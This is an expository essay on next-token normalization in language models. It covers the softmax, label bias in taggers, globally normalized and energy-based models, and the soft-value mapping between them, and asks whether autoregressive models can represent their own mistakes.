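# Next-Token Normalization and Whether Language Models Can Represent Their Own Mistakes

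## Next-token prediction, normalization and the argument that models cannot see their mistakes

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Most large ones in use today, including those behind chat assistants, are autoregressive. An autoregressive model calculates the probability of a whole text from a series of predictions, each about what comes next given the text so far. To generate text, the model makes one prediction, a sampling routine picks a continuation from it, and the model predicts again with that continuation added. This procedure never goes back to change an earlier word.

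Critics of next-token prediction have argued for years that a model which only predicts the next bit of text has no way to represent that the text as a whole has gone wrong, for instance that a proof rests on a false step or that a travel plan exceeds its budget. If they are right, people who supervise such models cannot expect to get a warning from them, and have a reason to want models that score complete texts instead. The argument depends on how a model converts raw scores into probabilities.

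### From tokens to probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. A model's vocabulary is the finite list of tokens available to it, and the size of this list, $V$, is commonly in the tens of thousands or more. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) defines a language model as a probability distribution over all finite strings of tokens from the vocabulary. An extra end-of-sequence symbol marks where a text stops, and the model predicts it as it would any token. The model makes each prediction from the prefix, which is the prompt plus all the tokens so far.

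*Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes how a language model usually turns a prefix into a prediction. A lookup table converts each token into a vector. A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, processes these vectors and produces a hidden state, the vector of internal activations at a token position. A final layer then maps the hidden state to $V$ raw scores called logits, one for each candidate next token. The logits can be any real numbers and need not add up to a particular value.

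The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Subtracting 100 from all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Any information in the overall level of the logits is therefore lost when they are converted to probabilities.

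A language model computes the probability of a whole text using the chain rule of probability, multiplying the probability of the first token by the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. In a small example from Cotterell and colleagues, "The" has probability 0.04 of coming first, "best" has probability 0.13 after "The", and the text has probability 0.22 of ending there. The text "The best" therefore has probability 0.04 × 0.13 × 0.22, or about 0.0011.

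### One denominator per token, or one for everything

Rescaling scores so that they sum to one is called normalization, and a designer can do it in two places. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, write both versions in matching notation. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ a response of $T$ tokens, and $s_t$ the prefix just before token $t$. The logit of token $y_t$ after that prefix is $q(s_t, y_t)$. Local normalization gives a product of softmaxes:

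$$p_{\text{local}}(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\exp q(s_t, y_t)}{\sum_{j} \exp q(s_t, j)}$$

The sum in each denominator runs over the candidate next tokens $j$. Global normalization starts from a function $R(x, y)$ that gives the complete response a single score, and divides once:

$$p_{\text{global}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp R(x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp R(x, y')}$$

Here the sum runs over every possible response $y'$. Both kinds of denominator are called partition functions. Globally normalized models are also called energy-based models. The energy of a response is $-R$, so low energy means a good fit.

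*Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks* (Andor, Alberti and colleagues, 2016) defines the global score of a response as the sum of its local scores. The formulas for the global and local models then have the same numerator and differ only in the denominator. The global model uses the same denominator for every response to a prompt. The local model's denominator is a product of $T$ sums, one for each prefix of the response, so two responses that diverge early have different denominators.

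A toy case makes the consequence visible. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, and responses of exactly two tokens. As an opening, A and B each score 0. After B, both continuations score 0 as well. After A both score −5, because A was a blunder and nothing good can follow it. The local model gives A and B a half each, then splits each half evenly, so all four responses end up with probability one quarter. The global model compares complete responses: the two that begin with B have weight 1 each, the two that begin with A have weight $e^{-5}$, about 0.007, and the blunder keeps less than one percent of the probability. In the local model the low scores after A vanished, because the softmax compared A's continuations only with each other. (Nothing prevents a local model from scoring A low at the outset. The toy case concerns bad news that arrives only in the later scores.)

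The local form is attractive because it takes less computation. If all responses have length $T$, it needs $T$ sums of $V$ terms each, whereas the global sum has $V^T$ terms.

| Vocabulary $V$ | Length $T$ | Terms in the local sums, $V \times T$ | Terms in the global sum, $V^T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 100,000 |
| 50,000 | 20 | 1,000,000 | about $10^{94}$ |

Even for a short sentence of twenty tokens, the global sum has $10^{94}$ terms, too many for any computer to add up. In the draft blog post *Why Energy-Based Models?*, Miranda (2026) compares normalization to repaying a debt, in small installments (one per token) for an autoregressive model and in a single balloon payment for a sequence-level model. Without a cap on length, the global sum has infinitely many terms and, as Cotterell and colleagues point out, may not be finite. Generating text from a global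 model is also harder because it usually requires slow approximate sampling, whereas a local model generates text token by token.

Finding which of two responses to the same prompt has the higher probability under a globally normalized model doesn't require computing the denominator. Both responses share it, so it cancels, and their scores can be compared directly. This is one reason whole-sequence scores appeal to people who want to check or rank finished texts, even if they would never use such a model to write.

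The formulas take the logits as given, but training determines what they are. During training, the model predicts each token of a text from the true tokens before it, even where it would have written something else, and its weights are adjusted to make the true next token more probable. This is called teacher forcing, after a teacher who gives a student the right answer to each part of an exam question before the student starts the next part. In use, the model conditions on the tokens it has generated itself. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) sets out this difference in its definitions of training and inference.

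### What it could mean to represent a mistake

Suppose a hall has 6 rows of 12 chairs and 5 rows of 9, and someone asks a model how many of 150 guests will have to stand. The model writes that 6 × 12 = 72, 5 × 9 = 45, 72 + 45 = 127, and 150 − 127 = 23, so 23 guests will stand. The third step should give 117, which makes the correct answer 33. The last step correctly subtracts the wrong total. There are at least four senses in which the model might be said to represent its mistake, and arguments about language models often switch between them.

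The first is *scoring*: the model gives the faulty text a lower probability than a sound one. This score is easy to compute from an ordinary autoregressive model. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) defines the energy of a response as the sum of the negative logarithms of its token probabilities, and suggests dividing by the number of tokens when responses differ in length. Suppose that, in the hall example, the model gives 117 a probability of 0.9 after "72 + 45 =" and 127 a probability of 0.04, that each number is one token, and that the two solutions have the same probabilities everywhere else. The faulty solution then has an energy higher by the logarithm of 0.9/0.04, about 3.1. Averaged over a solution of 40 tokens, the gap is less than 0.08 per token, which ordinary differences in wording could easily hide. A model can also write an error despite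 giving it a low probability, since sampling from these probabilities will produce 127 one time in 25 on average.

A model *encodes* a mistake if its hidden states differ in some regular way from those in correct solutions. In this example, the relevant hidden states are those the model computes for 127 and each token after it. If they differ in this way, a probe, which is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input, can learn to identify faulty solutions, including ones it wasn't trained on. The text itself may show no sign of the encoding, since the model could clearly encode the bad sum and still write that 23 guests will stand.

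A model is *correcting* the mistake if its later text repairs it. It might write that 72 + 45 is in fact 117 and continue from there to 33. A comment on the LessWrong post *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* describes a model reaching a wrong answer partway through a written monologue, then revising it and ending with a correct one. A model can also repair the mistake without mentioning it, for example by writing 150 − 117 = 33 as the fourth step, just below the incorrect 127.

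That leaves *reporting*, a true statement that an error occurred. When asked whether the solution is sound, the model might answer that the third step is wrong. It can do so without being able to give the right sum, so reporting does not require correcting. A report can also be correct by accident. A model that finds fault with every solution will be right about this one, but its reports help a supervisor only if it also accepts sound solutions.

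### The argument, premise by premise

The case against next-token models can be stated in five steps. This reconstruction combines claims from research papers, lecture slides and a company's blog posts, and their authors do not all hold every claim.

1. At each step the model's probabilities for the next token sum to one, even after a ruined prefix.
2. So later evidence cannot count against an earlier choice.
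3. Training shows the model only sound prefixes.
4. So the model neither encodes nor corrects errors in the text as a whole.
5. A score for the whole sequence would register such errors, and overseers could read it.

Premise 1 follows from the softmax, which makes the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1. After "72 + 45 = 127", the model can spread this probability over many tokens or put nearly all of it on one, but the total stays the same even though the solution is already wrong. *Think Consistently, Reason Efficiently* (2025) argues that because normalization happens independently at each step, it does not explicitly encourage consistency across a whole chain of reasoning.

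The second premise states the consequence shown in the toy case, that normalization divides out bad scores that come after a choice, so they never lower the probability of that choice. The argument comes from older work on programs that tag the words of a sentence or parse its grammar. Ideally, such a program would revise an early decision when a later word rules it out, but Andor and colleagues write that locally normalized models often have "a very weak ability" to do this, a weakness known as label bias. "Often" and "very weak" are milder than the "cannot" in premise 2. Logical Intelligence's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) defends the stronger wording. It claims that language models cannot easily revise an early entry when a conflict turns up later, because they commit to one token after another, and calls this "an inherent structural limitation" that more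 computing power will not remove. The company markets an energy-based model, Kona, as the alternative.

Premise 3 is about training, and it would matter even if the first two premises were false. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) stress in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* that under teacher forcing the model never conditions on its own predictions. When it later generates text on its own, an early error changes the prefix, so the next prediction starts from a kind of text that was rare in training, and the problem grows with length. *Residual Energy Based Models for Text Generation* counts this mismatch, called exposure bias, among the drawbacks of local normalization. These papers describe training on text that someone else wrote. Premise 3 is the stronger claim that this text is free of mistakes. The step to premise 4 needs the stronger claim, because a model trained on many of other people's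 errors, and on what those people did about them, would have had some chance to learn what an error looks like.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Manchingal, Kalia and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Energy-Based Models for Uncertainty-Aware Structured LLM Reasoning*, come closest to stating it outright. They argue that some errors exist only at the level of the whole output. For example, each day of a travel plan may be reasonable while the total exceeds the budget. They hold that scoring single steps, however accurately, cannot detect such an error, so the model delivers the bad plan without a warning. But premises 1 and 2 are about probabilities, and so about scoring, while premise 4 is about hidden states and later text. Someone who accepts the first two still needs a reason to think that what the softmax discards is also missing from the vectors that feed it.

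A better-known argument, from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, is closely related to premise 4. LeCun has long maintained that autoregressive language models are "doomed". His slides for a talk at Harvard (LeCun, 2024) start from a probability $e$ that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. If each token carries that risk independently and no error is undone, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. With a risk of one in a hundred, that probability is 37 percent for 100 tokens and under 1 percent for 500. The formula depends on the assumption that models do not recover from errors, which is the part of premise 4 that concerns correction. It does not involve a partition function. Miranda treats compounding errors and normalization as independent claims, and regards conflating them as the most common confusion in discussions of energy-based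 models.

Premise 5 adds a proposed remedy to the complaint. Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026) describes an energy-based model as assigning a single number to an entire chain of reasoning, with a high number meaning that something in the chain is broken. The company adds that its model can also score unfinished chains, which would let a system find the step that introduced the contradiction. Its founder, Eve Bodnia, went further in remarks published by SpaceDaily, saying that Kona "learns by recognizing and correcting its own mistakes". Manchingal and colleagues make a more modest proposal, in which a small separate model scores finished candidates from several language models and fixed rules check things like a budget exactly. With either design, an overseer looking at the hall problem would see a number next to the answer "23 guests"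 and would hope it was worse than the number next to "33".

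## Label bias: why a step-by-step tagger cannot take back a decision

Engineers encountered premise 2, the claim that later evidence cannot count against an earlier choice, decades before modern chatbots. Bottou's (1991) doctoral thesis on neural networks and speech recognition, *Une Approche théorique de l'Apprentissage Connexionniste*, has a chapter on the problem. According to Bottou's note on the thesis, finding a solution took three more years. Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira (2001) named the problem "label bias" in *Conditional Random Fields*.

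Their main target was the maximum entropy Markov model (MEMM), which McCallum had helped introduce the year before. An MEMM is a tagger that moves through a sequence from left to right and labels each item, for example marking each word in a sentence as a "noun" or "verb". At each word, it scores the possible labels using the word and the previous label, then puts the scores through a softmax. It is therefore locally normalized in the same sense as a language model, but it chooses labels for a separate input instead of choosing tokens.

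### A state with only one exit

Lafferty and colleagues explain label bias with a tiny model, adapted from Bottou, that distinguishes "rib" from "rob". The model reads one letter at a time and follows one of two paths of states. The letter "r" fits both paths, so each gets about half the probability. Suppose the next letter is "i", which fits only the "rib" path. The state on the "rob" path has only one exit, meant for "o". The probabilities of a state's exits must sum to one, so that exit gets probability 1 whatever the letter is. Both paths therefore keep their half, and the final "b" changes nothing. If "rob" was slightly more common in training, the model always outputs "rob", even when the input is "rib".

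Lafferty and colleagues tested this on noisy data in which each state produced its proper letter 29 times in 32. After training on 2,000 examples, an MEMM was wrong 42 percent of the time on 500 new ones, not much better than tossing a coin.

Bottou's phrase for the mechanism is "conservation of score mass". The input affects how a state divides its probability among the exits, but not how much leaves in total. To see this in symbols, let $x_{1:n}$ be the input and $d_{1:n}$ the decisions, and suppose that decision $i$ depends only on the input up to position $i$ and the decisions before it. Adding up all the ways in which the sequence could continue after the first $i$ decisions gives

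$$p(d_{1:i} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{j \le i} p(d_j \mid d_{1:j-1}, x_{1:j}) \times \sum_{d_{i+1:n}} \prod_{j > i} p(d_j \mid d_{1:j-1}, x_{1:j})$$

The sum on the right is always 1, because the probabilities of the options at each step add up to 1. Input after position $i$ therefore cannot change the probability of the first $i$ decisions.

Later input can still change which complete labeling is most probable, because one path may have to divide its probability among several continuations while another keeps all of its own. This is presumably why Andor and colleagues described the ability to revise as very weak rather than absent. But the effect can favor the wrong path. In *The Label Bias Problem*, Hannun (2019) considers three states with four, two and one equally likely exits. A path through the four-exit state has its probability divided by four, while a path through the one-exit state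 keeps its full probability and is the most probable, even though none of the three states uses the input.

Another of Hannun's examples shows that the softmax discards the overall size of the raw scores. A tagger trained mostly on sentences that begin with "the" receives the fragment "cat sat" and labels "cat" ARTICLE with probability 0.9 and NOUN with probability 0.1. Multiplying by the probability of the second label gives 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for the wrong labeling, ARTICLE NOUN, and 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.1 for the right one, NOUN VERB. Adding the raw scores instead puts the right labeling ahead, with 3 + 100 = 103 against 5 + 21 = 26. Both labels for "cat" had low raw scores, 5 and 3, where the familiar "the" would have scored 100, but the softmax still gave ARTICLE a probability of 0.9.

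As in any softmax, only the difference between the scores matters. Any part of a score that depends only on how well the word fits the previous label is the same for every new label, so it cancels. Hannun credits this observation to John Denker and Christopher Burges, who had proposed a system for reading checks.

### Normalizing once per sentence

Lafferty and colleagues discuss two repairs from Bottou's thesis before offering their own. The first merges the two states that follow "r", so that the model branches only after reading the letter that distinguishes the words. This works for "rib" and "rob", but it isn't always possible, and in larger models the number of states can grow enormously. The second connects every state to every other and leaves training to find a good structure, but then the designer can't build in what they already know about the task.

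Their own solution was the conditional random field (CRF), a globally normalized tagger in which a transition can amplify or dampen the probability that reaches it. On the noisy "rib" and "rob" data, the CRF had an error rate of 4.6 percent, compared with 42 percent for the MEMM.

Global normalization is practical for taggers when each label's score depends only on the input and the previous label. Hannun notes that an algorithm can then compute the global sum in about $c^2T$ steps for $c$ labels and $T$ words, while local normalization takes $cT$. For 45 labels and 20 words, that is about 40,500 steps compared with 900. A language model has no such shortcut because each of its logits depends on the entire prefix.

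On real text the gains were much smaller. Lafferty and colleagues tagged words from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of hand-labeled English, with 45 grammatical labels. The MEMM mislabeled 6.37 percent of words and the CRF 5.55 percent. A hidden Markov model, an older kind of tagger, mislabeled 5.69 percent. It is also locally normalized, but it avoids label bias because it predicts the words as well as the labels, so a word that fits a path badly lowers that path's probability. Adding spelling clues, such as capital letters and endings like "-ing", reduced the error rates to 4.81 percent for the MEMM and 4.27 percent for the CRF. These clues lowered the MEMM's error rate by 1.56 points, nearly twice the original 0.82-point gap between it and the CRF.

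### Two sentences that a local tagger cannot both get right

Andor and colleagues state label bias as a theorem, which they trace to Smith and Johnson's *Weighted and Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars Are Equally Expressive* (2007). The example behind the proof came from Michael Collins, who later became one of Andor's co-authors.

Suppose only two sentences ever occur. One is "a b c", with the correct tags A B C, and the other is "a b e", with the correct tags A D E. The word "b" takes the tag B in one and D in the other, and only the third word shows which is right. A tagger that labels each word as it arrives has to choose the middle tag after reading just "a b". Under local normalization, the two correct taggings have these probabilities:

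$$p(\text{A B C} \mid \text{a b c}) = p(\text{A} \mid \text{a}) \times p(\text{B} \mid \text{A}, \text{a b}) \times p(\text{C} \mid \text{A B}, \text{a b c})$$

$$p(\text{A D E} \mid \text{a b e}) = p(\text{A} \mid \text{a}) \times p(\text{D} \mid \text{A}, \text{a b}) \times p(\text{E} \mid \text{A D}, \text{a b e})$$

Each factor is at most 1, so each product is at most its middle factor. The two middle factors are the probabilities of B and D in the same softmax, computed from the same two words and the same earlier tag, so they add up to at most 1, and so do the two products. If a tagger gives the correct tags for "a b c" a probability of 0.9, it can give the correct tags for "a b e" at most 0.1, however large the network is and however much it is trained.

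A global model can get both sentences right even if each of its scores depends on no more of the input than the local model's scores do. Andor and colleagues use a scoring rule with a single parameter, $\alpha$. A tagging scores $\alpha$ for each pair of neighboring tags that occurs in the data, and another $\alpha$ for each word-tag pair that occurs there. For the input "a b c", the tagging A B C scores $5\alpha$. A D E scores $4\alpha$ because "c" never has the tag E in the data. A D C also scores $4\alpha$, and the other taggings score $3\alpha$ or less. With $\alpha = 5$, exponentiating the scores and dividing once by their sum over all 125 possible taggings gives A B C a probability of about 0.986. By symmetry, A D E has the same probability for "a b e". The two probabilities add up to 1.97, which no local tagger of this kind can match, and their sum approaches 2 as $\alpha$ grows. The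 tags B and D are still tied at the word "b" in the global model, but the third word breaks the tie because a low score there lowers the weight of the whole path.

Conversely, a global model can copy any local one by using the logarithms of the local probabilities as its scores. Global models of this kind can therefore express strictly more than local ones.

The proof assumes that each decision has access only to the input so far. If the tagger can read one word ahead, the probability of B given "a b c" and the probability of D given "a b e" come from different softmaxes, so both can be 1. Any fixed amount of lookahead still fails on some inputs, because repeating the word "b" often enough puts the deciding word beyond it. If every decision has access to the entire input, the result no longer holds. As Andor and colleagues point out, a local model can then represent any distribution over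 taggings, because the chain rule holds no matter which decisions depend on which words. The same reasoning underlies the general equivalence of local and global models.

### How much reading ahead is worth

Andor and colleagues also measured the effect, using beam search, which keeps the few best partial outputs at each step, extends all of them and again keeps the best. Greedy search keeps only one. Their taggers had access to three words on either side of the current one. Accuracy was averaged over several English collections and six other languages. A beam of eight barely helped the local tagger, which labeled 97.30 percent of words correctly, compared with 97.29 percent under greedy search. Global normalization raised accuracy to 97.47 percent, removing about one error in fifteen.

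The effect was far larger in parsing, where the program decides for each word which other word it grammatically depends on. Andor and colleagues trained some parsers that could not look ahead in the sentence and compared them with parsers that could. The scores are the percentages of words attached to the right word, all with beam search:

| Parser | Without lookahead | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|
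| Locally normalized | 81.35 | 93.07 |
| Globally normalized | 93.60 | 94.01 |

Removing lookahead lowered the local parser's accuracy by almost 12 points and the global parser's by less than half a point. Global normalization improved accuracy by 12 points without lookahead and by about one point with it. Andor and colleagues suspect that label bias explains much of that one-point gain. That is possible, since even their parser with lookahead uses only the words in the sentence around its current position.

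The paper's most vivid example of failure comes from sentence compression, in which the program shortens a sentence by marking each word "keep" or "drop". Given a sentence about Pervez Musharraf's appearance in court, the local model with beam search dropped every word. It did so because the local model gave the empty output a probability of 0.16, higher than the 0.13 it gave to the sensible compression that greedy search had found. The global model gave the empty output less than 0.0001. The local model's error is probably because, after a run of dropped words, dropping the next one is nearly certain, so each further drop barely lowers the probability of the empty output.

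### Equal in principle, different in training

Later models read the whole input before producing anything, so the theorem's condition no longer holds. In *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization*, Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2019) asked whether global normalization still helps when both kinds of model can express the same distributions. They suspected that search could also cause label bias. Suppose beam search keeps two candidates, one good and one bad. In a local model, the probabilities of the bad candidate's continuations must still add up to one, so some of them may score high enough to push good continuations of the other candidate out of the beam. A global model can learn to give all of the bad candidate's continuations low scores.

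Goyal and colleagues therefore trained both kinds of model using a smooth approximation of beam search. They started from either an ordinary local model or a "self-normalized" one, which is a local model trained to keep its denominators close to 1 so that its raw scores can be used as whole-sequence scores. The first task was to give each word one of 1,284 detailed grammatical categories, using either a one-way network, which has read only the words so far, or a two-way network, which has read the entire sentence. The second was German-to-English translation, scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of up to 100.

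| Task | Starting point | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, one-way (% correct) | ordinary | 83.90 | 83.93 |
| Tagging, one-way (% correct) | self-normalized | 83.35 | 85.50 |
| Tagging, two-way (% correct) | ordinary | 93.76 | 93.73 |
| Tagging, two-way (% correct) | self-normalized | 92.78 | 92.63 |
| Translation (BLEU) | ordinary | 29.28 | 26.24 |
| Translation (BLEU) | self-normalized | 27.71 | 29.27 |

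Of these cases, the theorem applies only to the one-way tagger, where the best global model beats the best local one by 1.6 points. When the tagger can read the whole sentence, the best local score rises by almost ten points and global normalization no longer has an advantage. In translation, Goyal and colleagues conclude that global models cope better with imperfect search. Global models do better from the self-normalized start, but local models do better from the ordinary start. The best global score, from the self-normalized start, and the best local score, from the ordinary start, differ by 0.01. So normalization can affect how well training goes even when it doesn't change what a model can express, but these results don't show that one kind of model is better overall.

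They also ran beam search on the raw scores of an ordinary local translation model, without the softmax, to use it as a global model. BLEU fell from 27.62 to 4.30. The level of the scores may mean very little in a model that wasn't trained to use it, although Hannun's "cat sat" example can suggest that the softmax hides a useful warning there.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A Globally Normalized Neural Model for Semantic Parsing*, found a similar pattern when they translated English requests into computer code. On ATIS, a small dataset of flight queries, global normalization raised accuracy from 75.63 to 76.32 percent. On Spider, a larger dataset for which they used a pretrained language model to read the input, global normalization changed accuracy from 73.79 to 73.69 percent. They conjecture that the stronger model learned the step-by-step probabilities well enough to remove most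 of the label bias without global normalization. Because they changed the dataset and the model together, it is hard to tell which mattered.

### Bland replies

Some researchers use "label bias" more loosely, to mean a preference for predictable text. In *Investigating Label Bias in Beam Search for Open-ended Text Generation*, Wang, Liu and Liu (2020) argue that label bias is largely why beam search tends to produce dull, generic replies in conversation. Many names can follow "Mr", so each gets a small share of the probability, which lowers the probability of any reply that contains "Mr". A stock phrase loses little probability because at most steps it has one obvious continuation.

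To measure this, Wang and colleagues had a model rank 50 stock sentences, such as "What do you do for a living?", together with a person's real reply. The real reply ranked 44.7th on average, while a random order would put it at about 25.5. The researchers then added a training objective that compared whole replies by their average logits. With it, the real reply rose to 35.1, which is still worse than chance. Human judges rated replies from 0 to 2 for how sensible and specific they were. They gave the original model 0.71, the retrained one 1.15 and human replies 1.53.

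The retraining clearly helped, but I doubt that these ranks measure label bias in the sense of the theorem.

The model had the same conversation as input at every step, so no evidence arrived late. If a thousand names can follow "Mr", a sentence with any particular name really is rarer than a stock phrase, and a perfect model would rank it lower under any normalization. The new objective's denominator contained only the real reply and a handful of beam-search rivals, so it trained the model to score the real reply above those rivals rather than to match how often people say each thing. Wang and colleagues leave open how far the problem affects stronger GPT-type models. Still, the ranks show that a sound reply can score badly just for being specific, so a search for improbable text may flag replies that contain no mistake.

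### "Tom likes tea"

A direct attempt to extend label bias to models of plain text comes from Ou (2022), in *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*. The training data are three sentences, one with a grammatical error: "Tom likes tea", "John likes tea" and "Alice like tea". Ou fits a local model that predicts each word from the word before it, and gives every unseen pair of words the same small probability, $\epsilon$. The model then scores two new sentences:

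$$p(\text{Alice likes tea}) = 0.33 \times \epsilon \times 1 \times 1, \qquad p(\text{Tom like tea}) = 0.33 \times \epsilon \times 1 \times 1$$

The scores are equal, although "likes" is more common in the data. The word "tea" gets a probability of 1 after the wrong "like", just as it does after "likes". A global model with similar word-pair features gives the correct sentence a log-probability of −7.06 and the faulty one −7.79, which makes the correct sentence about twice as likely. Ou concludes that label bias also affects models of plain text, and adds that the harm depends on the data and the model.

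The tie has a simpler cause, which is that both unseen pairs get the same $\epsilon$. A common alternative makes an unseen pair's probability proportional to how often its second word occurs. "Likes" occurs twice in the data and "like" once, so the local model's ratio would then be two to one in favor of "Alice likes tea", almost exactly the global model's ratio. A local model can even reproduce the global scores. If each name opens a third of all sentences, this requires probabilities of about 0.0026 for "likes" after "Alice" and 0.0012 for "like" after "Tom".

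Smith and Johnson review earlier proofs that, for a fixed set of grammar rules, probabilities that sum to one at each choice can define every distribution that any positive weights can, as long as the total weight is finite. They extend the result to the probabilities of parses given a sentence, and treat chains of labels as a special case. A CRF and a hidden Markov model can therefore express the same distributions, so any gain in accuracy from the CRF must come from how researchers fit the model.

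The theorem about "a b c" comes from the same two authors, but the two cases differ in what the model has to predict. An MEMM takes the words as given, so it loses no probability when a word contradicts its labels. A hidden Markov model or a model of plain text predicts every word, so it loses probability whenever an unexpected one arrives. Plain text also has no separate input that could arrive too late. Ou's example is about learning from little data, and shows that a global model may generalize better from three sentences than a local model with crude smoothing.

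### Evidence that arrives late

Premise 2 is correct for a tagger that has to label each word before reading the next, and both the theorem and the parsing scores support it. It is not correct for a language model that answers a prompt, because the whole prompt is in the prefix before the model produces its first token. The model is like a tagger that has read all of "a b c" before it chooses a tag. The same applies to the Sudoku puzzles that Logical Intelligence takes as evidence of an inherent structural limitation, provided that all the clues are in the prompt. In the hall problem, too, the model had all the information it needed to give 127 a low probability when it wrote that number. A network may still fail to work out in time where a choice will lead, but the cause is then a lack of computation or training, not the denominator.

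An agent, a language model that takes actions and receives results while it works, is a harder case. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent whether an order will arrive by Friday. The agent sends a query to the warehouse and writes to the customer without waiting for the result. It promises Friday with probability 0.8 and warns of a delay with probability 0.2. The warehouse then reports whether the item is in stock. If it is, the correct exchange had a probability of at most 0.8, and if it is sold out, at most 0.2. This is the "a b c" and "a b e" problem again, with the warehouse's answer as the third word. Andor and colleagues mention in a footnote that some applications receive their input one word at a time. Ou gives live speech recognition as an example, where the program must output each word shortly after the speaker says it, and cites work in which switching to global normalization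 significantly improved the results.

But an agent, unlike the tagger in the theorem, can correct an earlier message by writing another. The tagger has exactly one tag for each word, and no tag means "the last one was wrong". Once "sold out" is in the prefix, a locally normalized model can give a probability close to 1 to "I was wrong about Friday; the item is sold out." If a promise followed by a correction counts as an acceptable outcome, the agent can do well in both cases, and the limit of 1 no longer applies. Whether current models write such corrections is an empirical question. Some parsers have a limited version of this ability to respond to earlier mistakes. Andor and colleagues describe work that added a step after every decision to estimate whether the structure so far was correct. The step improved considerably on plain local models, but less than full global normalization did.

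A global score would not take back the message either. The global parser without lookahead did well because it could keep several candidate parses open and choose among them at the end of the sentence. An agent that has already written to the customer has no alternatives left. It could have waited for the warehouse to reply before writing, which amounts to Bottou's repair of branching only after the deciding letter. A locally normalized model can do that as well as any other.

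## What next-token models can express about whole sequences

A language model processes the whole prompt before generating a response, so by the chain rule it can in principle represent any distribution over responses, including one in which early mistakes are rare. This requires the score of an early token to reflect what comes later. Blondel and colleagues worked out exactly what a next-token model must learn to include in that score to match a model that scores complete responses.

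### Moving the future into the next-token score

They start with a global model whose score for a response is a sum of immediate scores $r(s_t, y_t)$, one for each token. This covers every global model, because a score for the finished response can go entirely to the last token, with zeros before it. For responses of two tokens, where $s_1$ is the prompt $x$ and $s_2$ is the prompt plus $y_1$, the model is

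$$p(y_1, y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(r(s_1, y_1) + r(s_2, y_2)\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the global partition function. Adding up the probabilities of all responses that begin with $y_1$ gives the probability of $y_1$ itself:

$$p(y_1 \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(r(s_1, y_1)\big) \sum_j \exp\big(r(s_2, j)\big)}{Z(x)} = \frac{\exp\big(r(s_1, y_1) + V(s_2)\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The term $V(s_2)$ is the logarithm of the sum over $j$. In reinforcement learning, it is called the soft value of the prefix $s_2$, and it measures how good the possible continuations of that prefix are. It is "soft" because it acts as a smoothed maximum. If two continuations score 10 and 0, the soft value is 10.00005, so the better continuation determines most of the value and the other adds a little.

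The right-hand side is a softmax over first tokens, with $r(s_1, y_1) + V(s_2)$ as the logits. Dividing the probability of the whole response by it leaves an ordinary softmax for the second token. For longer responses, the same two operations, summing and dividing, repeat from the last token back to the first, and they give

$$q(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + V(s_{t+1}), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_j \exp q(s, j)$$

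A token's logit is its immediate score plus the soft value of the prefix it creates. Nothing follows the end-of-sequence token, so its logit is just its immediate score. The mapping can be inverted to recover immediate scores from logits, so it is a one-to-one correspondence (a bijection) between the two kinds of model.

In a small example, two opening tokens, a and b, both have an immediate score of 0. Each has two possible continuations, with weights (exponentiated scores) of 4 and 4 after a, and 1 and 1 after b.

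| Opening | Weights of continuations | Soft value | Probability from immediate scores alone | Probability with soft value added | Probability in the global model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4, 4 | log 8 ≈ 2.08 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| b | 1, 1 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The four responses have a total weight of 10, and those that begin with a account for 8 of it. A model that normalizes only the immediate scores at each step gives each opening a probability of 0.5. Once the logits include the soft values, the softmax gives the opening a a probability of 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8, without a global sum at that step. The same correction works in the earlier toy case, where the opening A was a blunder. The soft value is about −4.31 after A and 0.69 after B, so a local model that includes the soft values gives A a probability of less than one percent, as the global model did.

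The softmax after A still removes the low scores there, but this does no harm because the probability of choosing A already reflects them. In the probability of a complete response, each soft value appears once in the logit of the token that leads to a prefix and once, with the opposite sign, in the denominator at that prefix. These terms cancel, leaving only the denominator at the prompt, which equals the global partition function.

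Premise 1, that next-token probabilities sum to one even after a ruined prefix, therefore doesn't distinguish local models from global ones. In any distribution over texts, the probabilities of all the texts that begin with a given prefix add up to the probability of that prefix. Dividing each text's probability by the prefix's probability gives continuation probabilities that sum to one. In the toy case, the global model gives A a probability of about 0.007, but given A, it splits the probability evenly between the two continuations, exactly as the local model does. The low score of −5 remains in the global model's raw scores, but no probability conditioned on A reflects it in either model.

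### What the mapping recovers from a language model

To run the mapping backward, an engineer subtracts the soft value of the next prefix from each token's logit, which gives the token's immediate score. This takes about $V \times T$ operations for a whole response, compared with about $V^T$ to go from a global model to logits. Every existing language model therefore defines a whole-response score that anyone can compute.

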